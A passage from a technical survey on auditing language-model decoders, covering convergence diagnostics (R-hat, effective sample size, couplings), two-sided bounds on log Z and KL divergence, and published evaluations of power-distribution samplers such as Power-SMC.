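The numerator of R-hat estimates the variance of all the chains pooled together. When the chains agree, this is about the same as the variance within each chain, so R-hat is close to 1. If they have settled in different regions, the pooled variance is larger and R-hat rises above 1.

The two-token example includes a Metropolis-Hastings decoder that revises only the last token. In a chain started at aa, 50 of 100 states end in b, compared with 90 of 100 in a chain started at bb. With the reward as the test quantity, W is 0.172 and B/N is 0.08, so R-hat is 1.21. The decoder therefore fails both Gelman and Rubin's threshold of 1.1 and the 1.01 recommended by Vehtari and colleagues. They chose a stricter threshold because R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge.

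Software usually cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that R-hat also detects a chain that is still drifting. Vehtari and colleagues show that R-hat can still miss obvious faults. In one simulation, they ran four chains of 1,000 draws from a distribution with infinite variance and shifted one chain by two units, yet R-hat stayed close to 1. It also stayed close to 1 in a simulation where one chain had only a third of the variance of the other three.

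Their rank-normalised version replaces each value with its rank among the draws from all the chains, then converts the ranks to the matching values of a normal distribution. It then applies the same formula. This limits the influence of extreme values. To detect chains with the right centre but the wrong spread, they repeat the calculation on each draw's distance from the median and report the larger result. A text auditor might need both corrections for log-probabilities or lengths, but ranking makes no difference for a yes-or-no quantity such as "ends in b".

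R-hat is unreliable when the chains are short. Because successive states are correlated, what matters is a chain's effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = N / (1 + 2 · Σ ρ_t)

Here ρ_t is the correlation between states t steps apart. For the two-token decoder that proposes whole base-model responses, the correlation in reward is 0.622^t, so 1,000 states have an effective sample size (ESS) of about 233. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains and a total ESS of 400 before relying on R-hat. With four chains, that would take about 430 steps per chain here, although the decoder is within 0.004 of its target after ten steps.

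### What the auditor needs

R-hat requires the intermediate states of each chain. If a service returns only the final state, the auditor sees independent draws from one distribution, whether or not that distribution is the claimed policy. If the auditor treats two batches of these responses as chains, R-hat will be close to 1 even for the decoder that scored 1.21.

The chains must also start far apart. If the two-token decoder starts from base-model responses, all four chains begin with the same token one time in eight. In that case, R-hat would be close to 1 because this decoder never changes the first token.

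In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied R-hat to real text. They used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and tilted it towards 100-token completions with unusually high or low readability scores or log-probabilities. Each Metropolis-Hastings step cut the text at some position and regenerated what followed. They increased the tilt in ten stages of 40,000 steps and discarded every stage with an R-hat of 1.1 or more. Doubling the number of steps still changed some estimates of very rare events by almost 100%. They conclude that longer chains would probably help more than extra ones.

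### Tests for categories

A number may not capture what matters about a response. An auditor may care whether a chain produces refusals, partial answers or full answers, and these categories have no natural average.

Deonovic and Smith (2017), in *Convergence diagnostics for MCMC draws of a categorical variable*, compare how often different chains visit each category. The standard chi-squared test works for independent draws, but it rejects too often when successive states are correlated. They therefore divide its statistic by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), where φ is the probability that a state copies the previous state's category.

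Suppose one chain refuses in 60 of 100 states and another in 40. The ordinary chi-squared statistic is 8, with a p-value of 0.005. If φ = 0.5, the corrected statistic is 2.67 and the p-value is 0.10, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. A second test by Deonovic and Smith compares how often chains move between categories, such as from refusing to answering.

In simulations with three categories, both tests had a false-positive rate of around 5%. Their power fell as the correlation grew, and they worked poorly on segments of 100 states or fewer. In five chains of five million steps each, run on a statistical model of enzyme activity, both tests detected large differences between chains during the first million steps, as a more specialised diagnostic had. A text decoder that takes ten steps before delivering a response would give these tests very little data, so the auditor would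 have to run it for much longer than its users do.

### Distances between whole objects

Biologists use Markov chains to sample phylogenetic trees, which show how species descend from common ancestors. A set of trees has no average, so *Quantifying MCMC exploration of phylogenetic tree space* (Whidden and Matsen, 2014) replaces the variances in R-hat with mean squared distances between trees in the same chain and in different chains. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of moves that turns one into the other, where a move cuts off a branch and reattaches it elsewhere. Most tree samplers make similar moves.

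On 11 data sets, the statistic was between 1.000 and 1.007, even for two in which no tree appeared twice. These values are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the published formula divides the between-chain term by the number of samples, N, although that term lacks the factor of N that B has in the ordinary R-hat. Two chains of 1,000 trees would score only 1.004 even if trees were typically one move apart within each chain and three moves apart between chains.

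A text version could avoid this problem by using the ratio directly. For two long chains, the ordinary R-hat is roughly the square root of the mean squared distance between chains divided by the mean squared distance within them. The two chains of trees would then score 3. For text, the distance could be the number of edits between two responses, or the number of tokens after their longest shared opening, which better suits a sampler that cuts a response and regenerates the rest.

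*The Traceplot Thickens* (Duttweiler, Klus and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general method. The user chooses a distance, uses it to place every sampled object on a line, and then applies the usual diagnostics to the positions. These diagnostics include R-hat, ESS and traceplots, which are graphs of a chain's value at each step.

Duttweiler and colleagues' main example has three narrow, equally likely peaks at −3, 0 and 3. The sampler proposes values near its current position or near the negative of that position, so it jumps easily between the outer peaks but hardly ever reaches the middle one. With seven chains of 2,000 draws, the standard R-hat was 1.01 and the ESS was 6,237, yet only a seventh of the draws were in the middle peak, which should have held a third. When they instead used a distance that is small if the sampler can move easily between two points and large if it can't, R-hat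 rose to 2.84 and the ESS fell to 985.

Five chains also sampled networks with 15 nodes and 210 possible arrows. A traceplot of one arrow was uninformative because the arrow was nearly always absent. A traceplot based on the number of arrows by which two networks differ showed one chain in a different region from the other four.

The quickest way to place texts on a line is to measure each one's distance from a single reference text, but this can hide differences. With ab as the reference, aa and bb are both one token away, so a chain stuck at aa would look the same as one stuck at bb. Ordering the texts so that each follows its nearest neighbour preserves more information, but requires the distance between every pair. Tracking the target weight can also hide differences, because aa and ab have the same weight.

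### Chains can agree and be wrong

All of these statistics compare chains with each other. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that R-hat does not use the target distribution. An auditor therefore can't use it to check whether the decoder used the announced reward, beta or base model.

Multiple runs can agree with each other and still sample from the wrong distribution. With the two-token decoder that applies guidance only at the last token, every run draws from the same distribution, so two long runs agree on every test quantity and under every distance, and their R-hat approaches 1. But that distribution is at distance 0.235 from the target.

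A coding error can have the same effect. Suppose a Metropolis-Hastings decoder draws its proposals from the base model, but the code omits the proposal probabilities from the acceptance rule and accepts y′ with probability min{1, w(y′)/w(y)}. The base probability then enters twice, and the chain converges to a distribution proportional to p(y)² · exp(r(y)/beta). In the two-token example, it returns aa with probability 0.238 instead of 0.132 and ab with probability 0.026 instead of 0.132. All the chains converge to this distribution, which is at distance 0.106 from the target, so running them longer makes them agree more closely but doesn't remove the error.

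Even when the code is correct, chains can agree before they reach the target distribution, because they all start from samples of the same base model. If the base model opens 95% of its proofs with induction, four chains will all start with induction 81% of the time. The target might give half its probability to proofs by contradiction, but the four chains would not show this until one of them changed its approach.

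A chain may take a long time to revise an early decision. Karan and Du's sampler extends the text in blocks, starting each block's chain from the text the previous one produced. Each step cuts the text at a random point and regenerates what follows. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) points out that such cuts rarely revisit an early decision. If the choice of proof comes at token 10 of 500, a step has a 2% chance of reconsidering it. The chance that at least one of ten steps does so is 18%, and the chain may still reject the new proof.

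Whidden and Matsen found this kind of failure in a data set of 27 species. The likely trees formed two groups, the smaller of which had about 20% of the probability. Only two moves separated the groups' most likely trees, but the tree in between was so improbable that no chain visited it. In one test, eight chains stopped after 740,000 steps with R-hat values of 1.000 and 1.001 on the tracked quantities. None had visited the smaller group. Missing it raised the apparent support for four evolutionary relationships from 75–80% to 95–99%.

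Pairs of chains missed the smaller group in all ten tests, while sets of eight missed it in one. Whidden and Matsen also gave each chain three extra "heated" chains, which move more freely and sometimes swap states with it. With these added, pairs of chains found both groups in eight of ten tests. A text sampler could use heated chains with a larger beta or a smaller alpha. If the provider allows it, the auditor could also start some chains from responses that the base model seldom writes, such as proofs obtained by asking for a particular method.

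### Is there a diagnostic that always works?

Probably no diagnostic can reliably detect convergence in a reasonable time. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) considers a diagnostic with more information than most auditors have. It receives the code for one step of the chain, the starting state and an upper limit on the mixing time, which is how long the chain takes to get close to its stationary distribution from any start. It must accept if the chain is clearly within total variation distance 1/4 of that distribution by step t, and reject if the chain is still clearly further away at some multiple of t. In intermediate cases, either answer is acceptable.

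They prove that this is at least as hard as deciding whether two programs with random inputs have similar or very different output distributions. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of that problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size. If the diagnostic has to consider every starting state, the problem is coNP-hard, which is stronger evidence that no fast method exists. Without the limit on mixing time, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

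These are worst-case results that apply to every possible diagnostic. A provider may still be able to prove that a particular chain mixes quickly. For the two-token decoder with base-model proposals, the proof uses the largest probability ratio K.

### What couplings add

A coupling gives a bound on the distance to the chain's stationary distribution instead of a check on one test quantity. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, use two chains with the same rule:

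1. Run one chain for L steps, then start the other.
2. Advance both together, sharing their random choices so that they can land on exactly the same state.
3. Record τ, the leading chain's step count when they meet. From then on they move together.
4. Repeat many times. The total variation distance after t steps is at most the average of max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

If the paired chains usually meet quickly, the starting point soon stops mattering. In the two-token decoder with base-model proposals, both chains can receive the same proposal and use the same random number to accept or reject it. With a long lag L, the bound is 0.165 after three steps and 0.006 after ten, while the true distances are 0.119 and 0.004. For the decoder that revises only the last token, half the pairs would start with different first tokens and never meet, which would expose the fault.

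Too few repetitions can make the bound misleading. Biswas and colleagues sampled from two separated bell curves, starting all the chains on one side. With a lag of one step and 1,000 repetitions, every pair of chains met quickly in the nearer curve, so the estimated bound looked good. With 5,000 repetitions, some chains reached the other curve before meeting, and the estimate changed a lot. A lag of 18,000 steps gave consistent results.

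The method also works on large discrete problems. Biswas and colleagues used it to compare two samplers on a grid of 1,024 two-valued sites. *Lagged couplings diagnose Markov chain Monte Carlo phylogenetic inference* (Kelly, Ryder and Clarté, 2021) extended it to phylogenetic trees with up to 200 leaves, assessing all parts of the model jointly.

For text, an auditor could cut both responses at the same position and draw the same next token for both whenever possible. This requires control over the sampler's random choices. The bound could also stay large long after the sampler had become accurate, because the two responses would have to become identical token for token. Like R-hat, a coupling can't detect the programmer's mistake in the acceptance rule, because it measures the distance to whatever distribution the chain converges to.

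### Effective sample size and ancestry in particle methods

Particle decoders and soft best-of-N produce weighted candidates instead of a chain. For weights w_1 to w_N, the usual effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N, the number of candidates, when all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 when one candidate has nearly all the weight. In the two-token example, four candidates ending in a, a, a and b have weights 1, 1, 1 and 9, so the ESS is 12²/84, or about 1.7. A low ESS is a sign that the decoder is choosing among very few useful candidates.

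The ESS may be high only because the decoder found none of the texts the target favors. If all four candidates end in a, which happens 24% of the time, the weights are equal and the ESS is 4, its maximum, even though the target gives 79% of its probability to texts ending in b.

The problem is worse when good responses are rare. In the earlier example, where one response in a million earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the target at beta = 0.05 gives that response a probability of 99.8%. A decoder with 16 candidates will miss it in 99.998% of runs, and each of those runs will have the maximum ESS of 16.

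Resampling can also make the ESS misleading. It makes the weights equal again, so the ESS immediately returns to N, even if all N particles are copies of one. The auditor can detect this duplication by tracing each particle back to the earlier ones it came from and counting how many of the original particles still have descendants.

The number of distinct ancestors can fall quickly. With 16 particles and purely random resampling at every token, all the survivors descend from one particle after about 30 tokens on average, even if the weights are always equal. In a 250-token response, the final particles would then share most of their text. Many decoders slow this loss by resampling only when the ESS falls below a threshold.

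When only one ancestor survives, the final candidates offer no choice between different openings. The decoder may still sample from its target, because the user receives only one response. Even if many ancestors survive, the decoder may be inaccurate, since they may all have missed the same region.

Comparing separate runs gives the auditor more information. Each run of a particle method estimates Z from its weights, and Biswas and colleagues use a coupling to turn the variation in these estimates into a bound on the decoder's distance from the target. For soft best-of-4 in the two-token example, a long lag gives a bound of 0.29, compared with a true distance of 0.166. In the one-in-a-million example, however, nearly every run would produce the same estimate of Z, and the auditor would calculate a bound of zero unless a run found the rare response.

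## Can the distance to the target be bounded?

When a test rejects a decoder, the auditor learns that the decoder differs from its target, but not by how much. An upper bound on the distance is more useful if the provider claims only to approximate the target. If the auditor tolerates a KL divergence of 0.05, a bound of 0.03 supports the claim, while a bound of 3 is too loose to support or refute it.

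Unlike the coupling bound for particle decoders, a bound that uses an exact target sample can reveal a rare response that every run missed.

### Both divergences depend on log Z

Since π(y) = w(y)/Z, the logarithm of the target probability is log w(y) − log Z. Substituting this into the two KL divergences gives the formulas that Zhao and colleagues use to evaluate samplers:

KL(q‖π) = E_q[log(q(y)/w(y))] + log Z

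KL(π‖q) = E_π[log(w(y)/q(y))] − log Z

The second average requires exact samples from the target. Both averages require q(y), which an auditor can compute if the decoder picks each token from known probabilities.

For the two-token decoder that applies guidance only at the last token, the first average is −1.099 and the second is 1.339. With log Z = log 3.40 = 1.224, KL(q‖π) is 0.125 and KL(π‖q) is 0.115. Their sum, the symmetrised KL divergence, is 0.240. Log Z cancels in this sum, so an auditor who has exact samples and q(y) can estimate it without knowing log Z. Estimating each direction separately requires log Z, or at least bounds on it.

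### Bounding log Z from both sides

Soft best-of-N gives a lower limit on log Z. Each run estimates Z by Ẑ, the average of exp(r/beta) over its N candidates. These estimates are correct on average, but the average of their logarithms is at most log Z, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it.

For an upper limit, the auditor replaces one of the N candidates with an exact target sample and calculates Ẑ in the same way. The proof compares two kinds of run:

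1. Let h be the full record of a run, including every candidate and the choice among them. An ordinary run produces h with probability q(h).
2. In a modified run, the auditor puts an exact target sample in a random position, draws the other N − 1 candidates from the base model and returns the exact sample. This run produces h with probability π(h).
3. Most factors cancel in the ratio of these probabilities, leaving π(h)/q(h) = Ẑ/Z.
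4. Taking logarithms and averaging over ordinary runs gives E_q[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(q(h)‖π(h)).
5. Averaging over modified runs gives E_π[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(π(h)‖q(h)).

Neither divergence can be negative, so log Z lies between the two averages. The gap between the averages is the symmetrised divergence between the two kinds of record. Each record contains the delivered response, and discarding the rest cannot increase a KL divergence. The gap is therefore an upper bound on the symmetrised divergence between the decoder's responses and the target.

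Zhao and colleagues extend this argument to sequential Monte Carlo. When the decoder resamples at every token, log Ẑ is the sum over tokens of the log of the particles' average weight. In a modified run, at least one copy of the exact sample must survive each resampling step. To their knowledge, the resulting upper bound was new.

The table gives the results for soft best-of-N in the two-token example, where log Z is 1.224.

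| N | Lower bound on log Z | Upper bound on log Z | Gap | True symmetrised divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.659 | 1.745 | 1.086 | 1.086 |
| 4 | 1.043 | 1.375 | 0.332 | 0.138 |
| 16 | 1.185 | 1.261 | 0.076 | 0.005 |

The gap is exact with one candidate, because the record contains only the response. With 16 candidates it is about 16 times too large, because most of it comes from differences between the rejected candidates, which the user never sees.

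The auditor can use Pinsker's inequality to convert the gap into an upper bound on total variation distance. The inequality implies that the distance is at most half the square root of the symmetrised divergence. For N = 16, this bound is 0.138 and the true distance is 0.029.

The bounds on log Z also help test a different decoder on the same target. With the bounds from soft best-of-16, the auditor could place KL(q‖π) for the guided decoder between 0.086 and 0.162.

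### Where the method comes from

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, introduced the two-sided approach for statistical models. They got the lower bound by moving from an easy distribution to the target through a series of intermediate ones, and the upper bound by running the process in reverse from an exact sample. They explain that the upper bound is harder because it requires showing that no regions with a lot of probability have been missed, while a lower bound only requires finding some.

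They also show that an ordinary run overestimates log Z by more than b with probability below e^(−b), so an overestimate of more than 3 happens less than 5% of the time. The same limit applies to underestimates from runs that start with an exact sample. Both limits concern log Z, so to bound the divergence, the auditor still has to average over repeated runs and allow for sampling error.

Grosse and colleagues got exact samples by simulating data from their models, and they knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real data. A language-model auditor can get exact samples for infilling the same way, but needs rejection sampling for most other targets.

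### Measurements on language models

Zhao and colleagues applied these bounds to language models, apparently for the first time. Their experiments covered three tasks:

- **Toxic stories:** The 33-million-parameter version of TinyStories wrote 20 tokens. The target weighted each story by the probability that a classifier would judge it toxic.
- **One-star reviews:** GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" with 10 tokens. The target weighted each review by a classifier's probability that it had one star.
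- **Infilling:** TinyStories filled a gap of 15 tokens, given the 10 tokens that followed. Results are averages over 2,000 different endings.

They used rejection sampling to get exact samples for the first two tasks. Every method they compared produces a sampler that samples one token at a time, so they could compute q(y). PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method) and DPG (distributional policy gradient) train the sampler directly. PPO minimises KL(q‖π), and DPG minimises KL(π‖q). Contrastive twist learning and SIXO instead train a value estimate, or "twist", that guides the choice of each token.

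Each cell gives KL(q‖π), then KL(π‖q), in nats, the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.37, 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.27, 4.90 |
| Contrastive twists | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.93, 8.87 |
| SIXO | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.34, 7.43 |

These divergences are large for a provider who claims to sample from the target. On toxic stories, PPO's divergence is 0.98 nats, from which Pinsker's inequality shows only that the total variation distance is at most 0.70. On infilling, its divergence is 19.37 nats, so the passages it wrote were, in geometric mean, about 260 million times as likely under its own distribution as under the target.

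For the first two tasks, Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z from bounds with 500 candidates and used the same value for every method. If that value were too high by 0.1, every KL(q‖π) would be 0.1 too high and every KL(π‖q) 0.1 too low, but the ranking of methods within each direction would not change. They estimated the other averages from 2,000 samples in each direction, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.05 to 0.10. Collecting the 2,000 exact samples took several hours for toxic stories and less than an hour for reviews.

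### What the second direction adds

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(q‖π) and contrastive twists had the lowest KL(π‖q), as their training objectives would predict. The two directions differ more clearly in infilling, where PPO had a slightly lower KL(q‖π) than SIXO but nearly twice the KL(π‖q). An auditor who examined only the samplers' own passages would have preferred PPO, although it gave much less probability to the target's passages than SIXO did.

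We would expect this pattern from a sampler that misses modes (whole kinds of response). Suppose one kind of response should appear 5% of the time, but a decoder produces it only once in a million responses and is otherwise correct. Then KL(q‖π) is only 0.05, while KL(π‖q) is 0.49.

A high KL(π‖q) can come from a missing mode or from many small errors in token probabilities that add up. The auditor can investigate by reading the exact samples with the largest w(y)/q(y), which are the ones the decoder underweights most. If they are all refusals, for example, the decoder probably refuses too rarely.

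### When the bounds mislead

A lower bound can settle at the wrong value when the decoder misses rare, high-weight text. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues conditioned TinyStories on writing a 10-token continuation that the classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws, which suggests that log Z was around −12 or −13. When they drew complete continuations from the base model, generally none qualified. The lower bound was then about −36, because the researchers had added a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. When learned twists guided each token, the upper and lower bounds met with far fewer candidates.

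In the earlier example where one response in a million earns a reward of 1, log Z is 6.2 at beta = 0.05. With 16 candidates, almost every ordinary run gives log Ẑ = 0, so the lower bound looks stable. Inserting an exact sample gives an upper bound of 17.2, and the gap correctly shows that the decoder is far from its target. If the auditor inserted one of the decoder's own responses instead, both numbers would almost always be zero, and the decoder would wrongly appear to match its target.

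One exact sample is enough to calculate an upper bound that is valid on average, but it reveals little about missing modes. If the decoder never returns a kind of response that has 10% of the target's probability, a single exact sample has a 90% chance of missing it too. The auditor therefore needs many exact samples, either for the same prompt or across similar prompts.

A strong tilt may leave the auditor with no exact samples, which is why Zhao and colleagues gave no upper bound when they raised the toxicity probability to the tenth power. The auditor could then use r_max/beta as an upper limit on log Z. In the one-in-a-million example this limit is 20, which is valid but too loose to help much.

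The gap can also miss a fault in the decoder's final step, because it depends on the candidates' weights, not on which candidate the decoder returns. Suppose a soft best-of-16 decoder computes every weight correctly, but a bug makes it always return the first candidate. Its outputs then follow the unchanged base model. In the two-token example, the true symmetrised divergence is 1.086, but the gap is still 0.076. The bound applies to the algorithm as described, so the auditor also has to check that the code selects candidates according to their weights.

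### Estimating the decoder's own probabilities

The direct formulas for KL divergence use delivered responses, but q(y) is intractable for many decoders. Soft best-of-N, for example, can return the same text from different sets of candidates, and q(y) is a sum over all such sets.

*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) estimates this probability by reconstructing how the sampler might have produced a given output. For soft best-of-N, the auditor keeps the response, draws N − 1 new candidates from the base model and calculates w(y)/Ẑ. The average over many reconstructions is q(y). With one reconstruction per response and a rejection sampler as the reference, the estimate equals the gap in the two-token table. More reconstructions tighten the bound. For N = 16, ten per response would reduce it from 0.076 to about 0.012, while the true value is 0.005.

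In one experiment with AIDE, the correct distribution had two modes and the sampler's candidates covered only one. Estimates of log Z suggested that the sampler had nearly converged, but AIDE detected the missing mode. In another, a sampler that ignored the data produced the right average number of clusters, so a check on that number missed the error, but AIDE detected it.

AIDE can also compare a sampler with an approximate reference, such as a very long run of a slower algorithm, when no exact samples are available. *Quantifying the probable approximation error of probabilistic inference programs* (2016) had already defined a "subjective divergence" from such a reference sampler. In a problem where Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka could also sample exactly, the approximate and exact references gave nearly identical estimates. But if the reference and the decoder both miss the same kind of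 response, the estimate can be close to zero.

*An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference* (2021) instead averages the symmetrised divergence over simulated problems and also covers samplers with hidden variables. This approach suits infilling, where every simulated problem comes with an exact sample.

Metropolis-Hastings decoders are harder to assess. AIDE reconstructs a run by running the chain backwards from the delivered response, which is accurate only if the chain stayed close to equilibrium throughout. A decoder that starts from a base-model response usually doesn't meet this condition. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka found that AIDE overestimated the divergence of such samplers, and they do not yet consider it practical for them.

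The modified runs also fail for plain best-of-N. The inserted exact sample will sometimes have a lower reward than another candidate, and best-of-N would never return it in that case, so the divergence between the records is infinite. One direction has a simpler bound:

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[r(y)]/beta + log Z

Beirami and colleagues show that KL(q‖p) is at most log N − (N−1)/N, so the auditor can bound KL(q‖π) with only the decoder's average reward and an upper bound on log Z. For best-of-4 in the two-token example, with the exact log Z, the bound is 0.190, while the true value is 0.003. The bound is loose because many responses have the same reward, and it should be much tighter for long texts with few ties. It doesn't limit KL(π‖q), so it can't rule out missing modes.

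### Particle decoding on larger models

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses particles to speed up models with up to 70 billion parameters. A small model drafts several continuations, and the large model's probabilities determine which ones survive. The target is the large model's distribution. On several GPUs, the method was 5.2 times as fast as ordinary decoding, and its accuracy stayed within 3% of the large model's on reasoning, instruction-following and coding benchmarks.

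Emara and colleagues prove that the bias from one round of drafting and weighting, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The constant depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two models, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant in full, so it gives no numerical limit for a particular decoder. The theorem also doesn't cover errors that accumulate over many rounds, which they leave to future work. They rely on benchmark accuracy to check the complete procedure.

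Two-sided bounds would be unusually easy to apply here. The large model's probabilities sum to 1, so log Z is zero, and every ordinary run of the large model produces an exact sample from the target. An auditor could insert these samples into the particle runs and bound the divergence of whole responses without rejection sampling.

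## What have checks of published samplers found?

The closest thing to an audit of published decoders is an October 2026 study in which Talwar and colleagues examined three samplers for the power distribution. They concluded that none gets close to its target with a realistic amount of computation. They attribute the samplers' accuracy gains to searching for texts to which the base model assigns high probability, not to following the power distribution. The samplers' developers see the same gains as support for the power distribution.

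### What the developers claim

All three samplers normally use alpha = 4. Karan and Du build an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and take ten Metropolis-Hastings steps after adding each block. With Qwen2.5-7B, their sampler solved 70.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The same model scored 74.0% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On programming problems, the sampler scored 62.2% and the trained model scored 56.1%.

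In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) replace the Markov chain with lookahead. They multiply each candidate token's low-temperature probability by an estimate of ζ, which is calculated by raising the probability of every possible continuation to the power alpha and summing the results. The estimate uses eight sampled continuations for each of eight candidates. They report 70.8% on MATH500, at up to ten times the speed of the Markov chain.

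Power-SMC (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) is a sequential Monte Carlo method with 64 particles. It scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 28 times for the Markov chain.

These scores don't show how close the samplers come to the power distribution. The most direct check is a toy problem from Ji and colleagues with only four possible texts. The base model starts with a plan 40% of the time and a guess 60% of the time, but the power distribution starts with a plan 55% of the time because one planned answer is the most likely text overall. Low-temperature sampling starts with a plan only 16.5% of the time. With little computation, the lookahead sampler came closer to the exact power distribution than the Markov chain. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that on real text, the lookahead sampler has further bias because it considers only a few candidates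 and looks only a limited distance ahead.

### Is the Markov chain just climbing?

Talwar and colleagues ran 400 Metropolis-Hastings steps and compared them with a greedy hill climber, which accepts or rejects a proposal using only the ratio of target weights, not the proposal probabilities. As alpha increased, the sampler behaved more like the climber. The chains also stopped exploring and stayed at high-probability texts.

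The chain's resemblance to a climber is weak evidence of an error. If the proposals come from the base model, the correct acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and (p(y′)/p(y))^(alpha − 1). Alternative blocks of text can differ by tens of nats in log-probability. With alpha = 4, even a proposal that is 10 nats less likely than the current text has an acceptance probability of e^(−30), so a correct chain would almost certainly reject it too. The lack of movement is more worrying, because a chain that hardly moves in 400 steps is unlikely to lose its dependence on its starting point in the ten steps that Karan and Du allow.

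The comparison also depends on the proposal probabilities, because Karan and Du draw proposals from the base model at temperature 1/alpha. In the two-token example with alpha = 2, suppose the current text is bb and the proposal is ab. Under the target, ab has 1/25 the weight of bb, so the climber accepts it with probability 0.04. But low-temperature sampling proposes ab about 41 times less often than bb, and the correct rule compensates by always accepting it.

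Talwar and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that the lookahead sampler tends to choose whichever candidate happened to have the single most likely continuation. They reason that the probabilities of long continuations can differ by hundreds of nats, so the largest of the eight sampled values dominates the estimate of ζ. Ji and colleagues' results fit this only partly. Their accuracy was best at alpha = 4 or 5 and lower at 8, so alpha does affect the sampler. Accuracy also fell by 4.29% on average when they removed a correction for the bias from using few continuations.

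### How many particles survive?

Power-SMC draws each token at temperature 1/alpha. Azizi and colleagues prove that this minimises the variance of the next weight update among proposals that depend only on the text so far. The update is then the sum of p(v)^alpha over all possible next tokens v, so it doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws. Particles lose weight where the base model is uncertain, and differences in weight between particles build up over the text.

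With 64 particles and alpha = 4, Talwar and colleagues found that the effective sample size (ESS) fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling step. By the end of generation, the particles shared only six distinct prefixes.

Azizi and colleagues had reported a milder version of the same problem. Their ESS after the first 64 tokens was 14.5 with the full alpha from the start, and 27.5 when they raised alpha gradually over the first 100 tokens. The second figure is higher partly because alpha had reached only about 2.9 by token 64. On average, about 14 distinct ancestors survived each resampling step, and repeated resampling reduces that number further. Talwar and colleagues' account of the method doesn't mention the gradual increase, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

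These figures can be interpreted using a result from *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the Power-SMC team. With many particles, ESS/N is approximately e^(−D), where D is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the target and the proposal distribution. An ESS of 8 out of 64 particles gives a D of about 2.1 nats for a block of 64 tokens. If every block of a 600-token answer added as much, the total would be about 20 nats, and weighting complete answers without resampling would take hundreds of millions of candidates. Resampling reduces this number, but it selects partial texts based only on their probability so far.

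Talwar and colleagues also compared the base-model log-likelihoods of texts from Power-SMC at alpha = 1.5, 2 and 4. Under the power distribution, these should rise with alpha, but they stayed in a narrow band that barely moved. The comparison covers only one MATH500 question and one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Talwar and colleagues attribute the narrow band to having fewer than ten effective samples, which suggests that the texts came from a single population of particles. Particles in one population share much of their text, so their likelihoods will be similar even if separate runs give varied answers. A fairer test would take one delivered answer from each of many runs, on many questions.

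The evidence on diversity is also inconclusive, because samplers with quite different distributions can solve the same problems equally often. Azizi and colleagues drew up to 16 independent answers per problem and measured how often at least one was correct. They got nearly identical results for Power-SMC and the Markov chain, and they say this confirms that the two share a target. Talwar and colleagues found that Power-SMC did poorly on this measure, but they used particles from a single run because independent runs would have taken too much computation.

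### Can simpler methods match the accuracy?

Talwar and colleagues tested whether likelihood search explains the gains by building a version of best-of-N with no importance weights. It generates 16 texts at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest base probability and replaces the rest with copies of them. They compared it with Power-SMC, ordinary best-of-N, and a model they fine-tuned to match the power distribution. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, then on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

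| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 39.0, 28.6 | 73.1, 35.9 | 38.9, 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1, 31.4 | 75.4, 35.1 | 41.7, 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6, 31.9 | 76.9, 35.8 | 46.6, 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, highest average log-probability | 67.2, 32.2 | 77.0, 36.5 | 43.8, 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0, 29.7 | 76.9, 32.6 | 45.6, 26.5 |
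| Fine-tuned model | collapsed | 78.4, 41.0 | 43.6, 29.2 |

On MATH500, best-of-N with resampling comes within a point of Power-SMC for every model. With one answer to each of 500 problems, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about two points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the base model's improvement comes from lowering the temperature, which raises its accuracy from 39.0% to 63.1%.

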